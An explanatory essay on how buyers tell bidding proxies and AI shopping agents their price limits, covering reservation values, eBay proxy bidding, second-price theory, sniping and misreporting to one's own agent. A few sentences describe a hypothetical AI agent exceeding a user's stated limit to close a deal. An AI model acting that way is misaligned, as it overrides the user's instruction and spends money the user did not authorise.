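# How buyers tell automated agents their price limits, and where it goes wrong

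## Reservation values, proxies and the second-price rule

Anyone who delegates a purchase has to convey, in some form, the highest price they would pay. People have long left such instructions with brokers and auctioneers, and since the 1990s with software too. The auction site eBay asks each bidder for a maximum and then bids on their behalf, and AI agents now shop and negotiate from requests in ordinary language. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on AI agents in markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe the core problem of designing such an agent as finding out what its user wants and then honouring it. Both parts of this problem arise even with a price limit, which is about the simplest preference a buyer can have and is often a single number.

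### One buyer, four prices

Joan wants a particular pair of headphones. If only one person were selling them, she would pay up to $200, but a nearby shop sells the same pair new for $150. She has $300 to spend this month. A private seller online also has a new pair. Joan hopes to get it for $110 and opens with an offer of $90.

Her reservation value, about $150 here, is the highest price at which she would rather buy from this seller than walk away, given her alternatives. Economists also call it her maximum willingness to pay, or we can call it her "limit" for short. Her budget, $300, is the money she can or may spend. It determines which purchases are possible, but not whether this one is worth making. The $110 is her target price, which she aims for but will give up if she has to. The $90 is an opening offer, which leaves her room to go up as she negotiates.

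Joan's limit with the private seller is $150, even though the headphones are worth $200 to her. Paying the seller $160 would leave her $40 better off than having no headphones, but buying from the shop would leave her $50 better off, so she should refuse any price above $150. In general, a buyer's limit is what the item is worth to them minus the gain from their best alternative. If the shop stocked only an older model, worth $170 to Joan and priced at $140, she would gain $30 from buying it, and her limit on the newer pair would be $170.

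Her limit therefore changes when her alternatives change, even though her budget stays the same. If the shop sells out, her limit rises to $200, and if the shop cuts its price to $130, her limit falls to $130. The $150 figure is approximate because a trip into town costs something and a shop takes returns more readily than a stranger does.

An agent that confuses these figures can follow its instructions and still serve Joan badly. If she tells it only that she has $300, it could pay $190, which is within her budget but $40 more than the shop charges. If she tells it $110 and it treats that as her limit, it would turn down the headphones at $125, and she would end up paying the shop $150. Her budget can also be lower than her limit. If she had only $120 in her account, the headphones would still be worth buying at $130, but she could not pay for them.

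### How a bidding proxy works

Suppose the private seller auctions the headphones on eBay instead. Joan can then use a proxy, meaning software that bids, bargains or buys for users on their instructions. eBay's help page *Automatic bidding* asks buyers to enter the highest price they are willing to pay. The system then bids in increments, enough to keep the buyer in the lead but never above that price.

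The figure Joan types is her maximum bid, which may differ from her reservation value. Even a buyer willing to reveal her true limit has to subtract shipping, which eBay charges on top of the bid. If postage is $8 and her limit is $150, her maximum bid is $142. The bid is also a contractual obligation, so Joan cannot enter a figure to see what happens and then change her mind.

In this example, postage is free and the auction starts at $80. eBay's minimum increment is $1 when the current price is between $25 and $99.99, and $2.50 when it is between $100 and $249.99. One other bidder, Peter, is interested.

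| Event | Maximum bid entered | Displayed price | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction opens | none | $80.00 | nobody |
| Joan bids | $150 | $80.00 | Joan |
| Peter bids | $120 | $122.50 | Joan |
| Auction closes | none | $122.50 | Joan wins and pays $122.50 |

Joan's bid registers at the starting price because nobody else has bid. Peter sees $80 and enters $120. The proxy immediately bids $122.50 for Joan, one increment above Peter's maximum. Joan pays $27.50 less than her limit. If Peter had bid first and Joan second, the displayed price would still have gone from $80 to $122.50.

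The exact price is the second-highest maximum plus one increment, or the highest maximum if that is lower. If Joan had entered $121, she would have won at $121, with the last rise smaller than a full increment.

*Social Big Data Analytics of Consumer Choices* (2017) explains that eBay hides the highest maximum until someone outbids it, and that a bid between the displayed price and the maximum does not reveal it. From the displayed price of $122.50, Peter can tell only that Joan's maximum is at least that much. If he then bids $160, he takes the lead, the displayed price rises to $152.50, and anyone watching can subtract the increment to find that Joan entered $150. But by then Peter has committed himself to buying at a price above her maximum.

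Under the second-price rule, the highest bidder wins and pays about the second-highest bid. In the pure form, the Vickrey auction, each person submits one sealed bid and the winner pays exactly the second-highest. Varian (1995), in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, points out that an ordinary spoken auction, in which the price climbs until one bidder remains, produces nearly the same result, since the price stops climbing when the second-highest bidder drops out. eBay combines the two by showing a rising price while keeping maximum bids hidden. *Marginal Expected Revenue for Jointly Ranking Auction and Fixed-Price Listings* (2026) describes the outcome as similar to that of a Vickrey auction, apart from the small bid increment added to the price.

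Under this rule, Joan's number determines whether she wins, but the price she pays depends on Peter's. In a sealed auction where the winner pays their own bid, she would have paid her full $150, and to win for less she would have had to guess Peter's bid.

### Closing rules, and values that depend on other people

The table leaves out time. An auction with a hard close ends at a fixed moment, so a bidder can bid too late for anyone to respond. The alternative is automatic extension, which keeps the auction open until a set time has passed without a bid. *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (Roth and Ockenfels, 2002) compares the two rules. At the time, eBay used a hard close, and Amazon, which then ran its own auctions, used automatic extension with a ten-minute window. In the paper's example, a bid one minute before the scheduled end moves the close to nine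 minutes past schedule, and another bid eight minutes after the first moves it to seventeen minutes past schedule.

Extension windows vary. Trade Me's *Place a bid* says the New Zealand site adds two minutes whenever someone bids in the last two. eBay, for decades the standard example of a hard close, now uses one only in some auctions. *Say Goodbye To Sniping?*, by Liz Morton, who edits a trade site for online sellers, quotes eBay Australia's announcement that from 17 August 2026 a bid in the final minute of any auction there would reset the clock to 60 seconds. Four days after that date, Steiner (2026) noted in *Is eBay Extended Bidding Bad for Buyers?* that the American help page still described a test in some categories. By early September, Morton (2026) described a recent expansion to more categories across all of eBay's marketplaces in *eBay September 2026 Seller News*. Most of the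 research on eBay bidding comes from the hard-close years, so anyone applying it to a current auction should check which rule that auction uses.

So far Joan has known what the headphones are worth to her, and nothing Peter does could change that. Economists call this a private value. An item with a common value is worth about the same to everybody, but nobody is sure how much, so other people's bids carry information. Real goods mix the two. Roth and Ockenfels had this in mind when they chose to compare computers with antiques. Most of the computers were new, with retail prices that anyone could look up. An antique's value is often ambiguous and can take an expert to judge, so a bid from a known dealer gives other bidders evidence of what it is worth.

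The maximum bid a buyer gives a proxy is a single number, but the limit she has in mind may be closer to a rule for changing that number as she learns more. If Joan wants an old radio and would pay up to $150 on her own judgement, a $140 bid from a dealer might reasonably persuade her to go to $180. A proxy given her $150 maximum a week earlier would still stop at $150.

### From the limit to the price paid

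Joan's purchase involves five steps: she forms a price limit, she states it, the agent interprets her statement, the agent acts, and the seller responds. These steps are worth separating because a study of one is seldom evidence about another. For instance, an experiment on whether people enter their true value in a bidding form has no bearing on whether an AI agent would obey that figure.

Joan can make a mistake before any software is involved. If she forgets the shop, or never looks, she will settle on $200, and she can then overpay even if everything afterwards works perfectly.

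A price limit is harder to state when the purchase is less exactly defined. People cannot fully or consistently specify what they want, a problem Shahidi and colleagues call the articulation limits of the principal, the person who delegates. In their housing example, a seller cares mostly about price and speed, while a buyer cares about location, schools, layout, age and many other things. The problem is milder with headphones. Joan's $150 limit is for a new pair, but she might pay up to $120 for a refurbished pair and $95 for a scratched one. eBay's form avoids the problem because each bid is for a single listing. An agent searching for headphones on Joan's behalf needs a limit for each condition, and she will probably give it only one number.

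The agent then has to interpret what it has received. A figure in a box marked "maximum" needs little interpretation, but "I'd like to spend around $150" could be a limit, a target or a budget, and it may or may not include postage. Shahidi and colleagues call errors of this kind the agent's synthesis limits, which include faulty inference and hallucination. They treat knowing when to defer to the user as a separate design problem, because an agent that can ask when it is unsure still has to judge which doubts are worth an interruption.

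An agent may also understand the limit correctly but exceed it (a limit breach), for example by offering $155 to close a deal that looks nearly done. eBay's pricing rule prevents this because the price can never exceed the winner's own maximum. A language model given the limit as one sentence among many in its instructions has no such built-in guarantee.

Finally, the seller may learn something about the buyer's limit and use it. Leakage is any passing of such information to the seller, whether the agent states it openly or reveals it through its behaviour. How much harm leakage does depends on how the parties set the price.

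Suppose the private seller haggles with Joan's agent instead of holding an auction, and would accept $90 for the headphones. Any price between $90 and $150 leaves both sides better off, and no rule determines which one they agree on. A seller who learns that Joan's limit is $150 can make a final offer of $149 and keep $59 of the $60 there was to share. This works only if the agent believes the offer is final. An agent that suspected the seller would rather take $120 than lose the sale could refuse. In the auction, knowing Joan's limit should not have helped an honest seller, because Peter's $120 fixed the price. Roth and Ockenfels mention that dishonest sellers use shill bidders to push the price up against a proxy. A shill who knew Joan's limit could bid $147.50 and make her pay the full $150.

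Varian pointed out in 1995 that purchasing software must know its owner's willingness to pay to do its job, and that a seller who learns this figure can take all of the owner's gain. He warned that keeping the figure secret is not enough, because sellers can estimate it from records of past purchases. Shahidi and colleagues expect sellers to use richer information about preferences to set personalized prices, and expect buyers' agents to withhold some of that information in response.

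Even an agent that discloses nothing can give its limit away. In Varian's example, a selling agent keeps its lowest price secret but accepts any offer above it. A buyer who starts at zero and raises the offer a little at a time gets the goods for just over the minimum. A seller can do the same to Joan's agent. If the agent's only instruction is to accept anything up to $150, a seller who asks $300 and comes down a dollar at a time will get $150. To do better, the agent needs some plan for when to hold out. Joan's target price and opening offer served that purpose when she bargained for herself.

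## What theory says about telling a proxy your true maximum

eBay has long advised bidders to enter the most they would pay, once and early, and to let the proxy do the rest. The advice rests on a theorem. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey showed that bidders with private values in a sealed second-price auction can do no better than bid what the item is worth to them. Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn (1990), in *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?*, recount the result and then ask why such auctions seldom occur. Much of the answer lies in conditions that the theorem needs and that real purchases often fail to meet.

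### The proof and what it assumes

Joan's limit is again $150, and she and her rivals each submit one sealed bid. Only the highest rival bid matters to her, since that is what she pays if she wins. The table shows what she gains from bidding truthfully, $30 lower, or $30 higher.

| Highest rival bid | Joan bids $120 | Joan bids $150 | Joan bids $180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | wins, gains $50 | wins, gains $50 | wins, gains $50 |
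| $135 | loses, gains nothing | wins, gains $15 | wins, gains $15 |
| $165 | loses, gains nothing | loses, gains nothing | wins, is $15 worse off |
| $200 | loses, gains nothing | loses, gains nothing | loses, gains nothing |

The general argument runs the same way. Write v for her value, b for her bid and r for the highest rival bid.

If she bids above her value, the result differs from that of a truthful bid only when r lies between v and b. In that case, she wins an item she would otherwise have lost, pays r, and ends up worse off by r − v.

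If she instead bids below her value, the result differs only if r lies between b and v. In that case she loses an item she could have had for r, and misses a gain of v − r.

For any other r, the false bid and the truthful bid either both win or both lose. If they win, the price is the same because it depends on r, not on b.

Joan therefore never does better by giving a false number than by giving the true one, and she sometimes does worse. Game theorists call telling the truth a dominant strategy in this case. Joan does not need to know how many rivals she has, what they will bid or whether they are sensible. That makes the result attractive for delegation, because a proxy needs only one number from her.

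The proof assumes that Joan knows v and that nothing she could learn from other bidders would change it. It also assumes that there is only this auction, with no identical item coming up next week. Everyone must bid at once, so that her bid cannot influence r, and the auctioneer must charge her the real r, not an invented one.

### A fixed closing time

Bids on eBay arrive over several days, and anyone who sees the price can raise their own bids. Ockenfels and Roth (2006), in *Late and multiple bidding in second price Internet auctions*, modeled such an auction with a hard close. A bid placed before the last moment always arrives, and rivals have time to answer it. At the last moment, each bidder can place one more bid, which nobody can answer, but it gets through only with probability p. This risk was real at the time, and many of the late bidders they surveyed had missed a close.

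Suppose Joan values a lamp at $100. Peter values it at $120 but bids incrementally, opening at the $60 minimum and raising his bid whenever someone overtakes him. If Joan enters $100 early, Peter keeps raising until he passes $100, and she loses. If she enters $100 in the last second, Peter has no time to raise his $60 bid, so she wins at $61 with the $1 increment and gains $39. If the probability p that a last-second bid is registered is 0.8, the late bid is worth $31.20 to her on average, while the early bid is worth nothing.

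Sniping can pay even for a buyer who would have won anyway. If Joan valued the lamp at $150, an early bid would win at $122.50, one increment above Peter's limit, and gain her $27.50. A late bid would gain her $89 if it arrived in time, so she should wait if late bids get through more than about 31% of the time.

But waiting is not always best. If Peter opened at $60 and then forgot about the auction, an early bid of $100 would win for certain at $61, and bidding late would only add risk. Joan cannot know before she bids whether Peter has forgotten or will keep bidding. Ockenfels and Roth prove that a bidder in their eBay model has no dominant strategy if the item is worth more to her than the opening price plus one increment.

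The failure here is mainly in the advice on timing. At the last moment, everyone is in effect submitting a sealed bid, and Ockenfels and Roth show that bidding one's true value then comes within one increment of the best possible result. The small gap remains because the price never exceeds the winner's maximum, so a bid just above the runner-up's maximum can win for slightly less. If Joan had somehow known that Peter's maximum was $60, a late bid of $60.50 would have won her the lamp for 50 cents less than her $100 bid did.

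So Joan can still tell her true maximum to a proxy of her own, as long as that proxy keeps it from the auction site until near the end of the auction. Sniping services offered this in 2000. One of them, esnipe, placed a predetermined bid a few seconds before the close, though it acknowledged that it could not guarantee that every bid would arrive in time.

Sniping against Peter exploits his mistake. Perhaps he thinks he is in an ordinary spoken auction, where people bid in small steps. Ockenfels and Roth show that late bidding can persist even among bidders who make no mistakes, so it may not die out as people like Peter learn.

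In a simple version of their example, Joan and Peter each value a book at $10, the minimum bid is $1 and p is 0.8. If both enter $10 early, the price goes to $10 and neither gains anything. If both instead wait and enter $10 at the last moment, four things can happen, ignoring increments.

| Late bids that arrive | Probability | Price | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.64 | $10 | nobody |
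| Joan's only | 0.16 | $1 | Joan, $9 |
| Peter's only | 0.16 | $1 | Peter, $9 |
| Neither | 0.04 | no sale | nobody |

Each bidder expects to gain 0.8 × 0.2 × $9 = $1.44. The seller's expected revenue falls from $10 to $6.72.

Neither bidder has a reason to abandon late bidding. If Joan bids early, Peter's strategy is to bid $10 at once, which eliminates her gain. His threat is believable because early bidding by both is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only their own strategy. If no one has bid by the last moment, each bidder's best move is to bid the full $10.

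Ockenfels and Roth do not claim that this is the only equilibrium, and when the bidders have different values, whether it exists depends on those values, on p and on the number of bidders. Wang (2006), in *Is Last Minute Bidding Bad?*, also objects that the bidders profit only because some bids get lost, which costs the auction house money, so one might wonder why it would not fix the problem.

As late bids become more reliable, snipers gain less from waiting together and more from sniping against an incremental bidder. With p at 0.99, each bidder's expected gain from mutual waiting drops from $1.44 to about 9 cents. A modern agent that can place a bid at an exact second would therefore gain little from tacit cooperation with other snipers but a good deal from sniping against slow human rivals.

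Late bidding has another use when values are not private. In a second model by Ockenfels and Roth, a dealer can tell a genuine antique from a fake and a collector cannot. Suppose a genuine antique is worth $200 to the collector and $190 to the dealer, the minimum bid is $20, and only one such item in four is genuine. If the dealer bids early, the collector learns that the item is genuine and outbids him. If the dealer waits, the collector has to decide whether to bid without knowing whether it is genuine. With p at 0.8, bidding $200 without knowing would lose the collector about $4 on average, because he would usually be paying $20 for a fake. The collector therefore stays out, and the dealer buys the genuine antique for $20 whenever his late bid arrives.

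### What automatic extension changes

Under automatic extension, Joan's last-second bid for the lamp extends the auction. Peter then has time to respond, and he raises his bid until he passes $100, just as he would have if she had bid earlier. Joan gains nothing by waiting, and she risks her bid not going through.

Mutual waiting over the book fails too. Each new bid must raise the price by at least the minimum increment and nobody will go above $10, so the auction can be extended only a limited number of times. In the last possible extension, both bidders push the price to $10 while bids are still sure to arrive, and neither gains. Both can foresee this, so neither has a reason to extend the auction into that stage. The same reasoning applies to the stage before it, and so on back to the scheduled close, so both bid $10 before then. For this result, Ockenfels and Roth must also assume that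 a bidder who will gain nothing either way would rather win than lose.

With automatic extension, the dealer also loses his advantage, because any bid he makes reveals that the antique is genuine and the collector can always respond. In the model, he never wins such an auction.

For an ordinary private-value purchase, automatic extension removes the main reasons for hiding a truthful maximum until the end, as long as rivals can respond in the time allowed. eBay's newer 60-second extension gives software ample time but may be too short for a person, especially one who has to think. Automatic extension does not restore a dominant strategy, and Ockenfels and Roth say that late bidding could still make sense under other assumptions. Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005) compared the ending rules in the laboratory.

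### Buyers who have not worked out their limit

The theorem assumes that the buyer knows her value. Rasmusen (2006), in *Strategic Implications of Uncertainty over One's Own Private Value in Auctions*, describes a colleague, here called Jeff, who entered $2,100 for a custom-made amplifier. Nobody else had gone above $1,400. Five minutes before the end, the price began to climb, and it reached $2,150. Jeff then thought hard about what the amplifier was worth to him and realised he would have paid $2,500, but the auction had already closed.

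Jeff had a private value but had not taken the trouble to find out exactly what it was. Rasmusen argues that this can be rational, because working out a value takes time and sometimes money, and the effort is wasted if the price ends up far below or far above the buyer's rough estimate.

Suppose Joan sees a used desk that could be worth anything from $0 to $200 to her, with every value equally likely. Measuring the room and checking the desk's condition would take effort she values at $9. If she bought the desk for $60 without checking, there would be a 30% chance that it was worth less than that to her, and in those cases she would overpay by $30 on average. Checking would therefore save her an average of 0.3 × $30 = $9, which just makes up for the effort. She should buy without checking if the price is below $60 and check first once it reaches $60.

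If Joan has time to respond, her best plan is to enter $60 and check what the desk is worth to her only if someone outbids her. If she finds that it is worth $170, she raises her maximum to $170. To an observer, she would look carried away by the bidding. In Rasmusen's model, the price at which a buyer should check her value rises with the cost of checking, and with automatic extension it does not depend on how many rivals she has. If checking cost Joan more than $25, she should skip it and bid her average value of $100.

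This gives rivals a new reason to snipe. A rival who knows his own value, and values the desk highly, would rather Joan did not investigate, because she might discover that she wants it more than he does. Under a hard close, he can wait to bid until she has no time to investigate. Rasmusen finds that he should also make a small early bid, because staying silent would reveal that he is a strong bidder waiting to snipe. A rival with a lower value bids early to prompt Joan to investigate, hoping she will find the desk is worth less to her than she assumed. Joan can protect herself by investigating before the auction starts, if that takes little enough effort. Automatic extension also protects her, but only if the extension lasts longer than she needs to make up her mind.

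*Learning by bidding* (Hossain, 2008) studies a buyer who cannot name her value but can tell whether a price she sees is above or below it, as seems true of many shoppers. In equilibrium, she keeps bidding up the price until it exceeds her value or she is in the lead. A rival who knows his value bids at the start if it is low and waits until the last period if it is high.

In these models, the $60 that Joan enters is the price at which she wants to reconsider, not her reservation value. An agent that treats it as final will reject desks she would have been glad to buy. Asking for her "true maximum" would not help, because she has not worked it out yet. Rasmusen notes that the same applies to an ordinary shop price, where a buyer has reason to think carefully only if the price is close to her estimate. An agent that asks for an exact limit before it has found any prices may therefore be giving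 her unnecessary work.

### Identical items sold one after another

Wang explains sniping by adding a second auction, without assuming lost bids or uncertain buyers. In his example, three people each want one item, and two identical items are auctioned one after the other. The three people's values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in a range. To include Joan, who values the item at $150, the range can be set at $0 to $200.

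In the second auction, two bidders remain and the ordinary theorem applies, so Joan should bid her full $150 if she is still there. In the first auction, a small change in her bid matters only if she is nearly tied for the win, so suppose the higher of her two rivals also values the item at $150. If she lets the first item go, she will face only the lowest of the three bidders in the second auction, and the price will be that person's value. She knows only that this value is between $0 and $150, which makes $75 on average, so she should pay no more than $75 in the first auction. The rule in this example is to bid half one's value in the first auction and all of it in the second.

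The second item lowers Joan's limit on the first, as the shop's headphones did earlier. The first item is worth $150 to her, but she expects to gain $75 by buying the second, so her limit on the first is $75 and she has not misreported anything. Someone who tells a proxy "$150" because the item is worth that much to her is being honest but has given it the wrong number.

Unlike her original value, the new limit also depends on what other people are willing to pay. If Joan sees an early bid of $60 from one rival, she learns that this person's value is at least $60, and she raises her estimate of the next price from $75 to $86.25. She then bids more in the current auction. Her rivals don't want that, so everyone waits until the last moment of the first auction to bid. Wang shows that this is the only symmetric equilibrium of his model once he rules out dominated strategies (those for which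 another strategy always does at least as well and sometimes does better).

Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, describes a general difficulty with truthful auctions. Honesty may not be the best strategy in a series of auctions, even if it is the best in each one taken separately. We would expect a buyer in such a series to bid more as her chances run out, as Joan does when she raises her bid from $75 to $150. Wojciechowska and Waterson (2024), in *Individual bidder behaviour in repeated auctions*, tested that prediction on eBay sales of the iPhone 4.

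For an AI buyer, this is perhaps the most practical objection to the simple advice, because an agent can search hundreds of listings in the time a person takes to read one. If it finds another pair of the same headphones closing tomorrow, the limit for today's pair should reflect that. To set that limit, the agent needs to know what the headphones are worth to Joan and how long she is prepared to wait, and it can't learn either from a single maximum.

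### An auctioneer who can see the maximum

LibreTexts' *Vickrey Auction* points out that the winner's bid in a sealed second-price auction reveals the most the winner would have paid. A spoken auction ends without anyone learning that maximum.

If Joan bids $150 and Peter bids $120, she should pay $120. But an auctioneer who sees both bids could claim that someone else had bid $149, and Joan would have no way to check. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which the seller charges the winner's whole bid and can explain the price by saying that the two highest bids were identical. If Joan expects this, she gains nothing by bidding her true maximum of $150, because she would pay all of it if she won. She has to bid less, as she would in an auction where winners pay their own bids.

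Rothkopf and colleagues offer fear of such cheating as one explanation for the rarity of Vickrey auctions. They put more weight on the risk that other people may profit from learning a bidder's true maximum, which exists even when the auctioneer is honest. Suppose Joan's $150 bid becomes public after she has won at $120. Anyone who deals with her later knows that she has $30 to spare and may capture part of it. If they can take a fifth, the truthful bid costs her $6. A bid of $130 would have won at the same price but shown only $10 to spare, costing her $2. Lowering her bid slightly could lose her the auction, but only when the price was already close to her limit and she had almost nothing to gain.

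A seller's reputation offers some protection against cheating. *Two Models of Bid-Taker Cheating in Vickrey Auctions* (Rothkopf and Harstad, 1995) finds that an honest seller will not choose the Vickrey format in its model of a single sale. In its model of a long series of sales, a trusted seller who cheats whenever cheating is profitable eventually destroys that trust.

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, ask which auctions don't require this kind of trust. They suppose the auctioneer communicates with each bidder privately and can break the rules in any way that no single bidder could detect. An auction is credible if the auctioneer still does best by following the rules. Their result covers revenue-maximising auctions in which only the winner pays and bidders have independent private values. Among these, the first-price auction is the only credible sealed format, and the ascending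 auction is the only credible one in which bidders have a dominant strategy.

In a first-price auction the winner pays her own bid, so the auctioneer can't raise the price by lying about the second-highest bid. In an ascending auction he can invent a rival bid, but he risks making the bidder quit because he doesn't know her limit. A sealed second-price auction takes only one round, but it loses that safeguard because bidders tell the auctioneer their limits at the start.

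eBay's proxy looks like an ascending auction to anyone watching the price, but the site already holds the winner's maximum. Joan has to trust it with that number, much as she would in a sealed auction. The site is not the seller, and it has said that it never discloses a maximum to sellers or other bidders, so a dishonest seller has to look for it with shill bids. (Sniping helps here too, since it leaves a shill little time.) An agent supplied by a shop, or by a platform that earns more when prices are higher, would put Joan back in the position of bidding to an auctioneer who can see her limit and has a reason to use it.

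Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) show in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* that even the optimal first-price auction stops being credible if the seller has private information about her own costs, while an English (ascending) auction can still achieve the best result credibly.

*Very Credible Auction* (2026) questions whether bidders can be held to their own maximums. Suppose Joan values an item at $150 and bids $110 in a first-price auction. She wins, but the auctioneer then says the price is $130. She would still rather buy, because the item is worth $20 more to her than that, so her announcement that she would pay at most $110 was never believable.

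### Misreporting to one's own agent

So far Joan has had reasons to keep her maximum from rivals, sellers and auction sites. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, show that under some conditions she can also gain by lying about it to an agent that works only for her.

In the model, each of two users reports a value to a software agent, and the agents bid against each other in a very long series of auctions for the same kind of item. The users' values stay fixed, and neither agent can bid above its user's reported value. The agents learn by minimising regret, which is the difference between what an agent has earned and what it could have earned by using the best single bid in every round. One standard method, multiplicative weights, starts by giving all permitted bids equal weight. After each round it gives more weight to the bids that would have done well,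 and it picks the next bid at random according to the weights.

When the agents' reported values are $100 and $50 under the second-price rule, the agent with the $100 value wins almost every time but pays only about $27 on average, not the $50 one would expect.

This happens because the $100 agent soon learns that bids above $50 always win. From then on, the other agent earns nothing whether it bids $5 or $50, so it has no reason to settle on $50 and keeps bidding across the range from $0 to $50. Those bids set the price the winner pays. Their average is a little above the middle of the range because the losing agent won a few early rounds with high bids, and these kept some extra weight.

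Suppose a user whose true value is $40 faces the same $50 rival. If she tells her agent the truth, it almost always loses. If she says $100, it wins almost every time at an average price of about $27, so she gains around $13 per item on average. But at least a fifth of the losing agent's bids are in the top fifth of its range, so she regularly pays between $40 and $50, which is within the limit she gave her agent but above her true maximum.

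Under the first-price rule, the incentive goes away. A winning agent that bids far above its rival wastes money, so it learns to bid lower. The rival could then sometimes win by bidding more, so it raises its bids towards its own $50. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that, for a broad class of learning methods, if the bidding settles into a stable pattern, the user with the higher value wins and pays about the second-highest value. The users are then effectively in a second-price auction, so the original theorem applies to what they tell their agents. The user with the $40 value who claimed $100 would win at about $50 and lose about $10 every time.

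The difference comes from how these agents learn. Kolumbus and Nisan mention earlier work in which the second-price auction did reach the truthful result when agents first spent a long period trying every bid at random. A proxy like eBay's, which bids up to the figure it holds, does not learn and so cannot produce the effect.

A companion paper, Kolumbus and Nisan's *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), generalises the idea by treating users' reports to their agents as moves in a "meta-game" above the game the agents play. Each agent responds as well as it can to the other's behaviour, which is partly a response to its own. A user can therefore change how the other agent acts by misinforming her own.

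Their example with two competing firms shows how this can backfire. Each firm's agent chooses how much to produce, the price is 1 minus total output, and production costs ½ per unit. If both firms report their costs honestly, each earns 1/36. If one firm tells its agent that its cost is only 3/8, the agent produces more, the rival's agent cuts back, and the firm earns 1/32. But if both firms choose their reports strategically, each reports 2/5 in equilibrium and earns only 1/50.

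Advertisers face a related choice when they use automated bidding. They usually enter a budget or a target average cost per sale, and software bids for them in many auctions. In *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023) ask whether an advertiser can gain by misstating these figures. Unlike Joan, the advertisers in their model want as much value as possible within the constraint and place no value on unspent money.

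In the paper's example, advertisers A and B compete for four ad slots under the second-price rule. A's true budget is 20 and B's is 49.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to B | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |
| Winner if A reports a budget of 20 | A | A | B | B |
| Winner if A reports a budget of 10 | A | A | A | B |

A wins three slots instead of two by claiming to have half as much money as it does. The value it gets rises from 42.1 to 72.1, and its spending falls from 19.11 to 10.

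Each agent bids a fixed fraction of its advertiser's values. When A truthfully reports 20, the agents can settle where A bids 70% of its values and B bids 91%. When A falsely reports 10, they settle where A bids its full values and B bids about 22%. B would still like slot 3, but slots 3 and 4 would then cost it 50 together, just over its budget. It keeps slot 4, which it wins even with low bids, and those low bids make the other three slots cheap for A. The agents could also have reached this division of slots after the truthful report, but the false report guarantees it by ruling out the division that is worse for A.

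Alimohammadi and colleagues find that advertisers can gain by misreporting under both the second-price and the first-price rule. In their model, the first-price rule removes the incentive to misreport only if the software must bid the same fraction of value on every slot. Bidding this way is not optimal under that rule, and the requirement may tempt advertisers to split their campaigns. The incentive to misreport weakens when competition is intense for every slot.

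### Buying one thing once

Little of this last group of results applies to an agent that Joan sends to buy a single pair of headphones. The learning agents needed thousands of nearly identical auctions, and a user who exaggerated her value had to accept some overpriced purchases to do better on average, which doesn't help someone who buys only once. The budget example needs one sum of money spread over several auctions at once. Both cases are closer to that of a company whose software buys supplies every day.

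Vickrey's argument also applies outside auctions, wherever Joan's limit decides whether she buys but doesn't affect the price. A shop's fixed price meets that condition, as long as the shop sets it without seeing her limit. If the headphones cost $140, an agent with a limit of $130 wrongly passes them up, and if they cost $160, an agent with a limit of $170 wrongly buys them. An agent given her true maximum of $150 decides correctly in both cases.

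In haggling, the limit a buyer reports does affect the price, so misinforming one's own agent becomes relevant again, although Kolumbus and Nisan do not model this case. Suppose the private seller would accept anything above $90. If Joan tells her agent $150, a patient seller may get close to that. If she tells it $120, the agent will keep refusing $149, and the seller may lower the price. But if the seller's minimum is $130, reporting $120 makes the sale fall through, even though both sides would have gained from it.

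How much Joan can gain by understating her limit depends on how well the agent bargains. If it can hold out for a good price while knowing that she would pay $150, she can safely tell it so. If it tends to concede up to whatever limit it is given, $120 is a sensible figure to give. In that case, an agent that guesses she would go higher and offers $125 undoes the protection she wanted.

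## How people used bidding proxies on eBay and Amazon

eBay's advice to enter a true maximum early appeared in 1999 on a help page about sniping, which Roth and Ockenfels quote. eBay said there that it would not accept complaints about the practice. A bidder who lost at the last moment had no reason to be upset, eBay argued, because somebody else had simply been willing to pay more. Some sellers gave the same advice, since a late bid that fails to arrive can lower the price they receive.

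eBay's argument works only if the figure in the proxy is the bidder's limit. Someone who enters $100 but would have paid $150 has every reason to mind when a rival takes the item for $102.50 with three seconds left. Bid records suggest that a good many people were in this position.

### Late bids under two closing rules

To compare eBay's hard close with Amazon's automatic extension, Roth and Ockenfels downloaded the records of 480 auctions that ended between October 1999 and January 2000. On each site, half the auctions were for computers (monitors and laptops) and half for antiques, and all had at least two bidders. They noted when each of the 2,279 bidders last bid.

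Amazon's moving deadline complicated the comparison because no bid there could arrive within ten minutes of the actual end. Roth and Ockenfels therefore timed each Amazon bid against the moment the auction would have ended without that bid or any later one. If a bid arrived two minutes before the scheduled close, the close moved to eight minutes after the scheduled time. A second bid four minutes after the scheduled time then counted as four minutes before the deadline.

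| Site and category | Bidders | Bidders whose last bid came in the final five minutes | Auctions whose last bid came in the final five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay computers | 740 | 9% | 40% |
| eBay antiques | 604 | 16% | 59% |
| Amazon computers | 595 | about 1% | about 3% |
| Amazon antiques | 340 | about 1% | about 3% |

The difference was even larger at the end. Of the 240 eBay auctions, 89 received a bid in the final minute and 29 in the final ten seconds. On Amazon, one bid arrived in the final minute, and only 28 of the 240 auctions ran past their scheduled close.

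eBay listed about ten times as many computers as Amazon, and bidders chose which site to use, so the closing rules may not explain why people bid later on eBay. Roth and Ockenfels' best evidence that the rules mattered comes from bidders' experience, which they measured by the feedback that a user's trading partners had left. Bidders with more feedback bid later on eBay and earlier on Amazon, although the Amazon result is statistically weaker. We would expect this if people learn that waiting helps under eBay's hard close but not under Amazon's automatic extension. A later laboratory experiment that randomly assigned bidders to the two rules found the same difference.

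However, the records compare experienced and inexperienced people at one moment rather than following the same people over time, so part of the pattern on eBay could arise because people who dislike sniping leave the site. Later eBay data show that some of these people do leave.

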